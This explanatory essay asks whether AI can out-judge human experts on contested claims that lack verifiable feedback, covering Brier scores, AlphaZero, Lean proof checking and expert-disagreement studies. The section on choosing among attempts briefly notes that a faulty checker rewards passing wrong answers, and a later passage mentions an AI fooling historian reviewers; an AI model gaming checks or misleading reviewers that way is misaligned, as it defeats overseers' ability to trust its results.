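# Can AI surpass humans at judging contested claims that lack verifiable feedback?

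## What is a contested claim, and what would it mean to judge one better than people do?

A contested claim is a factual claim about the past or present on which informed people disagree after seeing much the same evidence. One example is whether the virus behind COVID-19 reached people from an animal or from a laboratory. Another is whether the New Deal, Franklin Roosevelt's programme of the 1930s, ended the Great Depression. Specialists disagree on these questions even though they know the same files and statistics, and most of them know each other's arguments too.

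AI systems now play chess better than the best people and have become very strong at formal mathematics. In these fields, the rules of the game or a proof-checking program determine whether an answer is right. Contested claims have no such check. Could an AI still become better at judging them than the best human judges, and if it did, how would we know?

A claim that can't be checked isn't necessarily contested. Nobody can go back and watch Julius Caesar cross the Rubicon, yet historians agree that he did. Some contested claims are also settled later. Informed people disagree about who will win a close election a week before the vote, but most of that disagreement is gone a week after it.

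### When the answer arrives

Ground truth is the correct answer to a question, known independently of the judge being tested. How soon it becomes available varies considerably from question to question.

The answer to a question is sometimes available at once, as when a chess game ends or a program accepts a proof. Sometimes it comes later, on a roughly known date, as with an election. Other questions may be answered someday, but at no predictable time, for example if a government unseals an archive or a laboratory repeats an old experiment on a larger sample. For many questions, including most about why a past event happened, the answer never comes. For example, nobody can rerun the 1930s without the New Deal to see what difference it made.

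These lines blur when a claim is slow or difficult to check. The AI researcher Jason Wei notes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that it takes a moment to propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but years to learn whether the diet does a population any good. A question can also move from one kind to another. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) gives the example of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. An ordinary person in 2000 could only guess whether it would happen, but anyone in the street on the day itself will be able to look up and see. So saying that a claim can never be checked is usually a prediction that no evidence will turn up, and it can prove wrong if, for example, someone finds a box of letters in an attic.

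This matters for AI because people and machines both learn from verifiable feedback, a signal that reliably shows whether an answer was correct. Questions with immediate answers provide millions of these signals, elections provide a few slowly, and questions about the causes of the Great Depression provide none.

### Crisp tasks, fuzzy tasks and quarrels about words

A question can take a long time to resolve and still have a clear answer. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes differences in clarity using a spectrum from the AI researcher Jan Leike, which runs from crisp tasks to fuzzy ones. Success on a crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result, can be verified, and experts reliably agree on the correct answer. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria for success, and reasonable experts may disagree about them.

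A task can be fuzzy and still easy to supervise. Hardly anyone could write down the rule by which they recognise a bus in a photograph, but people do recognise buses, so they can mark an AI's answers. Bowkis and colleagues call fuzzy tasks hard to supervise when human judgement on them is systematically flawed. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium through which light waves supposedly travelled. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted it despite the lack of supporting evidence, and gave it up only after the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

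Contested claims tend to fall at this difficult end. When informed people split over a yes-or-no claim, one side is leaning the wrong way, so expert approval cannot establish the right answer. This is easy to miss because agreement and truth go together in domains with clear answers. Wei lists "objective truth" among the properties that make a task easy to train an AI on, and explains it as everyone agreeing what good solutions are. That definition works for Sudoku, but applied to the physics of 1880 it would have come close to counting the aether as an objective truth.

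Some apparent disagreements about the world are really disagreements about language. In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers calls a dispute verbal, roughly, when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what an expression means. He uses an example from William James, in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them, and people argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. They agree about who moved where and disagree only about what "go round" means. Chalmers's test is to bar the disputed word and see whether the parties can still find something to disagree about. Without the word "planet", for instance, it may be hard to find anything left of the argument over Pluto. The test has an exception for words so basic that the language has no substitute for them, because a dispute involving such a word may be real even though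 nobody can restate it.

Most real disputes mix disagreements about words, causes and values. Historians who disagree about whether the New Deal ended the Great Depression may partly be using "ended" differently, one to mean that output recovered and another that unemployment fell. If they stop using the word, that part of the dispute disappears, but they can still disagree about how the economy would have fared without the programme. This causal question is the contested claim proper. Whether the New Deal was worthwhile is also a dispute about values, because two people could agree on all its effects and still weigh them differently.

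Experts can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether a claim is accurate, because some read its wording more strictly. For *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news reporting, experts rated whether claims were factual, and most of their disagreement came from how strictly they applied the standard, with much less over the facts themselves. For example, one claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. An expert could rate this as false or as true enough, depending on how strict they were. An AI that disagrees with an expert about such a claim may still agree about the facts, so a raw rate of disagreement is poor evidence of which one judges facts better.

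### Scoring a judge who gives probabilities

A probability is more informative than a yes or no on a contested claim because it shows how sure the judge is. Probabilities are usually expected to be calibrated, meaning that, for example, about 70% of all the claims to which a judge gives 70% should prove true.

The usual overall measure of probability judgments is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in a meteorology journal in 1950. It is the average of (f − o)² over all the questions, where f is the probability the judge gave and o is 1 if the claim proved true and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A judge who gives 80% to a claim that proves true scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If the claim proves false, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

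Someone who answers 50% to every question gets a Brier score of 0.25, as the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* points out, so a forecaster has to score below 0.25 to do better than that. (Brier's original formula runs from 0 to 2 and gives double these values on yes-or-no questions, so it helps to check which version a publication uses.) The human crowd scored 0.15 on the forecasting questions in *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*. Comparing scores across different sets of questions tells you little, because some sets are easier.

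The score gives a judge no reason to exaggerate. Suppose that claims of a certain sort prove true with frequency p and the judge always answers f. The average score then works out as

p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

The second term is the penalty for poor calibration, and it is zero only when f equals p. If p is 0.6, a judge who answers 60% averages 0.24. A judge who answers 80% also leans towards the likelier answer but averages 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 they would average by answering 50%.

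A well-calibrated forecaster may still be unable to tell likely events from unlikely ones, which is most of what people want from an expert. ForecastWatch, a company that measures the accuracy of weather forecasts, describes forecasters who always predict the average climate and never a particular storm. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated and has an average Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. A colleague who can sort the days into those with a 10% and those with a 90% chance of rain, and is right about those chances, is equally well calibrated but averages 0.09.

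Calibration cannot be judged from a single verdict, because it compares stated probabilities with how often claims turn out to be true. Suppose an AI gives 70% to a claim that turns out false. This does not show that the AI is poorly calibrated, since a calibrated judge's 70% claims fail three times in ten. If the claim had turned out true, that would not have shown that the AI was well calibrated either.

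A handful of verdicts is also too few to show whether a judge has skill. The University of Virginia Library guide gives an example in which ten stock-market predictions and their outcomes are all generated at random. The predictions still score 0.218, better than the 0.25 earned by always answering 50% (lower is better), though over a long run such random predictions would average about 0.33. With ten verdicts at 70% confidence, chance alone typically moves the share that prove true by about 14 percentage points in either direction; with a hundred, by about five. These figures assume that the questions are independent. Ten verdicts about different details of one disputed event may all be right or wrong together, in which case they provide little more evidence than a single verdict.

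If the answers never become known, nobody can compute a score. Some definite share of the claims the judge rated 70% likely is true, but nobody can count them, so evidence about that share has to come from other questions.

### Better than whom?

To "surpass humans" could mean beating the average person, the best individual expert or the best organised group of people, which are very different standards. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) mathematically defines four grades of superhuman performance. An AI is weakly superhuman if its error is no larger than people's average error. To reach the medium grade, it must be at least as accurate as the average of everyone's answers, and to reach the strong grade, at least as accurate as the single most accurate person. The "super-strong" grade requires it to match, on each question, whichever human came closest.

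The average of a group's estimates can be more or less accurate than the best individual estimate. If the true value is 100 and three people estimate 80, 110 and 125, their average is 105, which is closer than any of their estimates. If they instead estimate 105, 130 and 140, the average is 125, and the best individual is much closer. Averaging cancels errors in opposite directions but doesn't remove errors that people share. This is a problem for contested claims, because experts in one field read the same books and can pick up the same errors.

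The super-strong sense hardly fits a contested yes-or-no claim. Each side has supporters, so some people are already right, and an AI can at best match them. Identifying those people also requires knowing the answer. Any sensible claim that AI surpasses people must therefore compare its accuracy over a set of questions with that of people who could have been chosen before the answers were known.

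Cunningham argues that an AI trained purely to imitate people can beat the average person just by being more consistent, and it may go further by combining what different specialists know. The interesting comparisons are therefore with the best individual expert and the best organised group, such as a panel of specialists or a team of superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments) whose estimates are carefully combined. Such a group is probably the hardest for an AI to beat, and an AI could outperform every member without outperforming the group as a whole.

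### Being better and being known to be better

A physicist who rejected the aether in 1880 would have judged better than most of the profession but could not have proved it. Goldman draws a general distinction between being an expert and having a reputation for expertise, either of which can exist without the other. On his account, an expert has a substantial body of true beliefs in a field, more than most people have, and can reach true answers to new questions in it. Someone with a reputation for expertise is only widely believed to meet that standard.

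An AI, like a person, can judge well without giving others good reason to trust its judgment. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) sets out two goals for AI here, a high capability for finding out what is true and justified trust in that capability. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the researcher Carl Shulman gave the example of an official who consults ChatGPT about how to regulate Google or OpenAI. The advice might be excellent, but because OpenAI makes ChatGPT, the official needs some reason to trust it beyond its sounding sensible.

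Tests that use human opinion as the answer key cannot supply that reason. Anthropic, the AI developer, built a benchmark from experienced safety researchers' preferences within 92 pairs of research proposals, and estimates that human researchers agree with its labels 77% of the time. A model that matched the labels more often than that would be good at predicting these researchers' preferences, but it would lose the mark if it chose differently because it saw a flaw they had all missed. Cunningham argues that whenever a benchmark treats human labels as the ground truth, we would not know when computers pass us. Little has changed since he wrote. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) finds no credible, independent infrastructure for measuring how well AI systems handle questions that call for judgement, including those about contested viewpoints.

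Goldman thinks a novice's best evidence about an expert may be the expert's track record. People who know no astronomy can check that an astronomer's eclipse predictions keep coming true, and can reasonably infer that the astronomer knows something they don't. They may then give some trust to the next prediction. Applying the same inference to an AI that judges contested claims means going from questions with known answers to questions that may never be settled. How much the AI's record on the first kind supports trusting it on the second depends on whether the skill carries over. The alternative is to examine the AI's reasoning directly, which is the aim of scalable oversight, a family of methods by which a weaker judge supervises a more capable system.

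## Why did AI overtake people at chess and mathematics?

AI has overtaken people mostly in fields where a program can check answers quickly and almost without error. During training, this checker identifies which of the AI's attempts succeeded. Later, it can pick the good attempts from many, and it lets outsiders accept results they could not have judged themselves.

The checker doesn't have to be good at the task. A few lines of code can recognise checkmate, though they couldn't plan an attack.

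### Learning from the results of games

Chess programs overtook the best human players without first learning from experience. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 by searching through huge numbers of continuations and rating the positions with features that grandmasters had helped to design. This worked largely because the rules of chess fix exactly what each move does to the board. A program can therefore calculate exactly which position a ten-move sequence leads to, even if it misjudges which side that position favors.

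AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, did without the grandmasters. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how it learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by self-play, which means playing against itself. They gave it the rules and no human games. It repeated the following cycle:

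1. A neural network takes in a position. It gives a probability for each possible move and a number v, which estimates the final result on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.
2. These outputs guide a search through possible continuations. The program then picks a move, favouring those that the search visited most.
3. The program plays both sides until the game ends, and the rules give the result z, which is −1, 0 or 1.
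4. Training adjusts the network so that v moves closer to z for the positions in the game, and the move probabilities move closer to the preferences that the search arrived at. The next games use the adjusted network.

Training adjusts v to reduce (z − v)², the same squared error used in the Brier score. As with the Brier score, an honest forecast scores best, which here means the average result from positions of that kind. Self-play therefore trains the system to forecast chess results as well as to play.

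Strong players can disagree about who has the better position in a complicated middlegame, and no rule of chess settles it. But AlphaZero learned to judge such positions very well because each came from a game that had a result. AI can learn to make judgements that nobody can check directly if a checkable outcome reliably follows.

AlphaZero started by playing random moves and overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, after four hours of training, with 5,000 specialised chips generating the games. Full training ran for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each, or nearly 2.9 billion positions. The fully trained program then played Stockfish 100 times, winning 28 games and drawing 72. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so its advantage came from better judgement about which moves to examine.

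Human skill did not limit this process. A program that learns by copying grandmasters is penalized for a strong move that none of them would play, whereas AlphaZero was rewarded for winning, whatever moves it played. The method also did not depend much on chess. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning in games, calls AlphaZero the first program to show that one method could be both general and strong.

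### From games to proofs

Training by trial and reward is called reinforcement learning. Developers have since applied it to language models, which start from human writing instead of random play. In a common version, the model writes several solutions to a problem with a known answer, and a program compares each final answer with the correct one. Training then makes the successful solutions more likely and the failed ones less likely. For programming tasks, automatic tests check the model's code instead.

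Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and one succeeds. Training can use the contrast between that attempt and the other seven. If all eight fail, there is no contrast, and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need many problems that the model can solve some of the time.

Grading against an answer key checks only the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right number through bad reasoning earns full marks. It also works only if someone already knows the answer, which rules out open problems.

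Lean, a programming language and proof assistant dating from 2013, avoids both. A proof in Lean spells out every step, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier results. Mathematicians first used Lean to avoid what the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes as repeated manual checking. Lean can also give an AI feedback on as many attempts as it makes. Someone has to state the theorem, but nobody has to know how to prove it. The AI can propose a proof, see where the kernel rejects it and try again.

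According to the timeline on the Lean website, Google DeepMind used Lean in this way to reach silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, and *Nature* published the work in November 2025. Less than a year later, one of Anthropic's internal models translated a known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had been working on the same task, as he recounts in his blog post *FLT* (Xena, 2026).

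### Choosing among many attempts

An AI that usually fails at a problem can still solve it reliably if it can make many attempts and check each one. Suppose an AI gets a hard problem right in 1% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. The chance that 500 attempts all fail is 0.99 to the power 500, or about 0.7%. A perfect checker would identify any correct attempt, so the AI would solve the problem about 99% of the time.

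Now suppose the checker passes every right attempt but also 5% of the wrong ones. Of 500 attempts, about 5 are right and 495 are wrong, and about 25 of the wrong ones get through. The checker accepts roughly 30 answers, of which only about 17% are right. In general, if a share r of attempts is right and the checker passes a share q of the wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are right is

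r / (r + (1 − r)q).

The number of attempts does not appear in this formula because ten times as many attempts would yield ten times as many right answers and ten times as many convincing wrong ones. On an easy problem, where half the attempts are right, a 5% error rate, respectable for a human reviewer, leaves about 95% of accepted answers correct. On the hard problem, 99% of accepted answers would be correct only if the checker accepted no more than about one in 10,000 wrong attempts. The rarer right answers are, the stricter the checker has to be, which makes it difficult to use fallible reviewers on the hardest questions.

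Adding more checkers helps if they make different mistakes. If one checker passes 5% of wrong attempts, adding a second that also passes 5%, independently of the first, raises the share of accepted answers that are right from 17% to about 80%. A third raises it to almost 99%. If all the checkers pass the same wrong attempts, the share stays at 17%. Human reviewers who trained on the same textbooks probably fall somewhere between these cases.

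Training with a faulty checker rewards wrong answers that pass as much as right ones. The model then gets practice at producing such wrong answers, and the 5% may grow.

Even Lean's kernel has had faults. In July 2026, a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, passed both the kernel and an outdated version of a separate checker, as Lean's creator explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026). The developers fixed the bug within an hour of the report that isolated it. They also added more checkers, including con-leche, which comes with a mathematical proof of its own reliability. Faults in the software that runs con-leche could still cause errors, so the team produced a second version in another programming language (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*).

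### Seventeen million lines

Those checkers soon had an important proof to examine. On November 20, 2026, much sooner than most forecasters had expected, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns where the zeta function, a function of complex numbers, equals zero. The locations of these zeros help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur.

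Alpöge, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), says he had been combining two ideas in a simplified setting and guided the work to a matching situation in the real problem. From there, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean rather than an ordinary paper. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, says this is probably more than people have ever written in the language. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. A referee reading 100 pages a day would need almost seven years to read that much.

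A day later, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) goes through four tests that Buzzard had set out nine days earlier in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026).

One test is whether the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means. This is easy to get wrong. Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Mathlib already had an expert-vetted statement of the Riemann hypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described a formal version some twenty months before the proof appeared, so nobody could have tailored the wording to fit the proof.

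The code also has to compile, and dozens of people reported that it did. Then it has to prove the intended statement, not a similar-looking one. To check this, the community put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Finally, the proof has to be valid. Lean's kernel accepted it, as did con-leche and several checkers that other people had written in various programming languages.

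The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran his own checks of the proof at the University of Waterloo. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. A separately written checker found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and results on which those theorems depend. On November 25 a group at Anthropic posted a version of only about 76,000 lines, which also passed.

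Rubinstein ran the first of these checks with the help of Claude Code, a tool from Anthropic, whose AI had found the proof. That would be a serious conflict of interest in ordinary refereeing, but it matters little here because the checking programs determine the result and anyone can rerun his scripts. People who distrust Anthropic, or know nothing about Claude's reasoning, have the same grounds for accepting the theorem as everyone else. They need to understand a short statement and trust a handful of small programs, but they don't need to read the 17 million lines.

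On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Torres notes that one expert had been reading it for months. Within hours of its release, readers using AI models reported problems with it. The draft is a tiny fraction of the length of Alpöge's proof, but it has no formal version, so people have to work through the argument to find out whether it is correct.

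Mathematicians accepted the proof without understanding it. Buzzard remarked that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett 2026, *After the heroes*). Rubinstein's guide for human readers had reached 265 pages by November 22 and still relied on thirteen assumptions it did not prove. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should give people insight and that this one does not.

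They have a point about what mathematicians want from a proof, but the theorem is no less certain. A proof-checking kernel can't verify a contested claim, however. If an AI claimed that the New Deal had prolonged the Depression and gave reasons that nobody could follow, people could judge the claim only by those reasons and the AI's record on other questions.

### What a historical dispute lacks

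A proof checker like Lean can only check a claim after someone has translated it into a formal statement. That translation can go wrong even in mathematics. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the equations of fluid flow did not correspond to the written proof. When the two differ, a valid Lean proof leaves the written argument unchecked. Nobody has a formal statement of "the New Deal ended the Great Depression", and anyone who tried to write one would have to reopen the argument over what "ended" means.

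AI could also learn chess through repeated trials, which historical disputes don't allow. AlphaZero could lose a game, adjust slightly and play again, training on billions of positions. Historians have one Great Depression and a limited number of other slumps to compare it with, each different in ways that may matter. An AI could write a million essays on the subject, but they would all draw on the same evidence.

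Contested historical claims also lack a final result to learn from. AlphaZero got better at evaluating middlegame positions because each game eventually ended in a win, loss or draw, but no such result shows whether an AI is right about what caused the economic recovery of the 1930s. People could score the AI's essays on the question, but their judgments would be fallible. In chess and Lean, greater skill at the task gives an AI almost no ability to fool the checker. A panel of historians doesn't have that protection against an AI that knows the sources better than they do. They may reject a correct argument because it is unfamiliar, or accept a wrong one because it is well written.

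AI could still catch up at judging contested claims, because general reasoning learned on checkable tasks may carry over to tasks that nobody can check. Much of judging a historical dispute involves skills also used in mathematics and programming, such as following a long argument or noticing that two statements conflict. A program can also check parts of the dispute, such as whether the dates fit and whether a document contains the words that a historian quotes from it. An AI that made fewer errors with dates and quotations would have an advantage even if nobody could score its final verdict.

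The doubt is about the remaining part, weighing evidence. A proof fails if one step is invalid, whereas a historical case usually consists of many weak pieces of evidence, some of them misleading. Practice at proofs may therefore do little to improve judgment about history. In a comment quoted by Mowshowitz, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to extend to "anything you can definitely test". Even that broad claim doesn't cover contested history. Williams thinks it possible that the ability hardly extends beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, so that AI could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Settling the matter requires comparing people and AI systems on questions about the messier world whose answers eventually become known, rather than proving more theorems.

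## How reliable are human experts when they disagree?

Disagreement among experts limits how reliable they can be on average, even when nobody knows the answer. If specialists split 60 to 40 on a yes-or-no claim, at most 60% of them are right. Over a hundred claims with that split, the average specialist gets at most 60 right, and fewer if the majority is sometimes wrong. An AI could therefore beat the average specialist on contested claims without being especially accurate. To learn how often the majority is right, or how well experts' confidence predicts their accuracy, researchers need questions whose answers eventually become known.

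### Experts against simple rules

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts fundamentally disagreed about how the Cold War was going, as Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* Tetlock collected predictions and waited to see which came true. According to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), he gathered about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts.

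Tetlock's project ran for almost 20 years. The experts usually rated the likelihood of three outcomes from 0 to 10, with the ratings adding up to 10. One sample question, which Collins gives in *Expert Political Judgment*, is whether economic growth will be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Tetlock compared the experts' answers with those from simple rules, such as rating each outcome by how often it had occurred in the past (its base rate).

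The experts had trouble beating base rates when forecasting changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. In their own fields, they also struggled to outperform experts from other fields. Harford writes that they were barely more predictive than "dart-throwing chimps", a comparison people have made about the study for years. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, object that the study never showed that experts were no better than the chimps.

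The economist Bryan Caplan has also defended the experts. As Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Caplan points out that Tetlock asked hard questions and offered only sensible answers. This helps random guessers, because they can't choose an absurd answer such as growth of a million per cent. But Collins thinks experts should be judged against simple rules, and they did poorly by that standard.

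An expert can know a lot and still forecast less accurately than someone who knows only the base rate. Suppose 20 of 100 governments fall in a given year. Someone who gives every government a 20% chance of falling gets a Brier score of 0.16 (lower is better). An expert identifies 25 governments as shaky, and 10 of them fall, compared with 10 of the other 75. The expert has found real differences in risk, and would score about 0.147 by giving the two groups their actual rates of 40% and 13%. But if the expert gives the shaky governments a 90% chance of falling and the rest 5%, the score is 0.214, which is much worse than the base-rate forecast. Overconfidence was one of the faults Tetlock found in experts.

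Specialist knowledge does help with some questions. Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. This is modest evidence, because the samples were small and the forecasters had little time to think. The events are also so rare that a single one can change which group looks more accurate. When the researchers rescored the forecasts under alternative histories, the specialists' lead grew if Iran had built a bomb before 2022 and disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

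### When experience produces skill

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for his work on errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who studied the intuitions of skilled professionals, gave two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment has to be regular, so that what the expert notices reliably indicates what will happen. The expert also needs a chance to learn those regularities through long practice with feedback that is "rapid and unequivocal".

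Kahneman and Klein (2009) consider medicine and firefighting fairly regular environments, but they regard long-term political events and the future prices of individual shares as effectively unpredictable. A regular environment can still involve a lot of luck. In poker, the best play often loses the hand, but players can learn it because it wins more over time.

Experts get no feedback on whether they are right about contested claims about causes. A historian may grow more confident over forty years of studying the Great Depression without ever learning whether she is right about what ended it. She may have had good feedback on narrower questions, such as when someone wrote an undated letter, because other records can confirm the date.

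These conditions apply to intuition, but a historian can also reach a verdict by setting out evidence that others can examine. Kahneman and Klein may also be slightly too pessimistic about long-term political forecasts, given how the specialists did on nuclear weapons. Still, their second condition is as much a problem for an AI as for a historian.

### The same data, different answers

Historians may disagree because they have read different files or belong to different schools of thought. Several experiments have removed the first cause by giving many research teams the same data and question.

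In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked whether football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. Their data covered 2,053 players in the top men's divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain, and every referee these players had met in their careers. Two people who did not know the research question rated skin tone from photographs. Twenty-nine teams then analysed the data however they thought best.

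The teams expressed their results as odds ratios. An odds ratio of 1 means that skin tone makes no difference to the odds of a red card, and 2 means that the odds are twice as high for the darkest-skinned players as for the lightest. The estimates ran from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Because red cards are rare, this range means anything from about 11% fewer cards to almost three times as many. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. This split exaggerates the disagreement somewhat, because two teams with nearly the same estimate can fall on opposite sides of the threshold for significance.

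The neuroscientist Rotem Botvinik-Nezer led a similar experiment on brain imaging. Seventy teams received scans of 108 people making risky decisions and tested nine yes-or-no hypotheses about activity in particular brain regions, according to *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* reports that no two teams prepared the scans the same way. The teams largely agreed on four hypotheses, with 84% finding the predicted activity for one and only 6% finding it for each of the other three. On the remaining five, between 21% and 37% of teams found the predicted activity.

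The widest disagreement was in social science, over whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as state pensions. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) asked 73 teams to test this using the same international surveys. The teams found effects that ranged from large and negative to large and positive. The researchers recorded the choices each team made in designing its tests, but these explained very little of the variation.

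In the red-card experiment, neither the analysts' prior beliefs, nor their expertise, nor other analysts' ratings of the quality of their work readily explained why their results differed. Capable people can evidently reach different answers in good faith, through a series of small decisions that each seem reasonable.

This doesn't show that experts are free of bias. The analysts had volunteered for a group project, and scholars who have defended one answer for decades may behave differently. A bias that every team shared would push all the estimates in the same direction, so it would not show up in the spread. On referee bias, Silberzahn and colleagues warn that their data can show an association between skin tone and red cards but not its cause.

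Some of the variation may come from the question rather than the analysts. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, notes that the immigration data included several measures of immigration and six of support for social policy, on subjects from healthcare to housing. Immigration could reduce support for one policy but not another, so two teams with opposite results might both be right. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answer that they had reproduced a common situation in social science, where researchers have a hypothesis and some data that seem suitable for testing it. Both points can be true, since many contested claims are just as loosely defined. Kummerfeld and Jones (2023), in *One data set, many analysts*, trace the variation partly to three avoidable pitfalls and think that better practice could also reduce it.

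One expert's analysis is therefore a poor guide to what experts as a group would find. A single analysis by an AI would be just as arbitrary, but an AI could run hundreds of reasonable analyses of the same data, which few human teams have time to do, and report how much they agree.

### Four months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, tested whether experts who disagree come closer together once they hear each other's reasons. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to the institute's summary, there were 169 participants, some of them superforecasters and the others experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They forecast how likely these dangers were to cause a catastrophe and could win money for explanations their teammates found useful.

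The median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither group materially changed the other's forecasts during four months of discussion.

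The two sides did move a little closer on extinction caused by AI. In Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), Karger, the institute's research director, said the AI experts' estimate fell from 6% to 3% and the superforecasters' from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap in percentage points halved, but the experts' estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters'. Karger advised against making much of the change, because news about AI could have caused it.

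He also described a survey that casts doubt on such small probabilities in general. Members of the public first put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 2%. When the researchers showed them the probabilities of other unlikely events, their median answer fell to one in 30 million. Experts are probably less easily swayed, but at the time nobody had run the same test on them.

People can understand each other's arguments and still disagree. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues studied 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical, who spent eight weeks reading, talking and searching for the questions that divided them. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, but their estimates remained far apart. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100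 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones. Learning the answer to one of the best questions they found for settling the matter by 2030 would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups. Historians who disagree about the New Deal may be in a similar position, with each side knowing the other's case and finding it unconvincing.

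The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares scores on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both groups did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about things that change slowly or rarely happen.

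Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Across four such questions about AI progress, experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% from superforecasters. The four questions are so closely related that they are nearly one question, so the result is only weak evidence that expertise helps in a fast-moving field.

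Combining forecasts helped considerably. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. (The best AI systems now score about the same as typical superforecasters on one running test, as Harford reports.)

The institute had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term views to trust, but it found no correlation between how well people forecast events up to 2025 and how worried they were about 2100. It had only 38 questions to score, and the groups were so close in accuracy that it could easily have missed a weak correlation. For now, though, outsiders can learn little from these scores about which camp to trust.

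### Choosing between two experts

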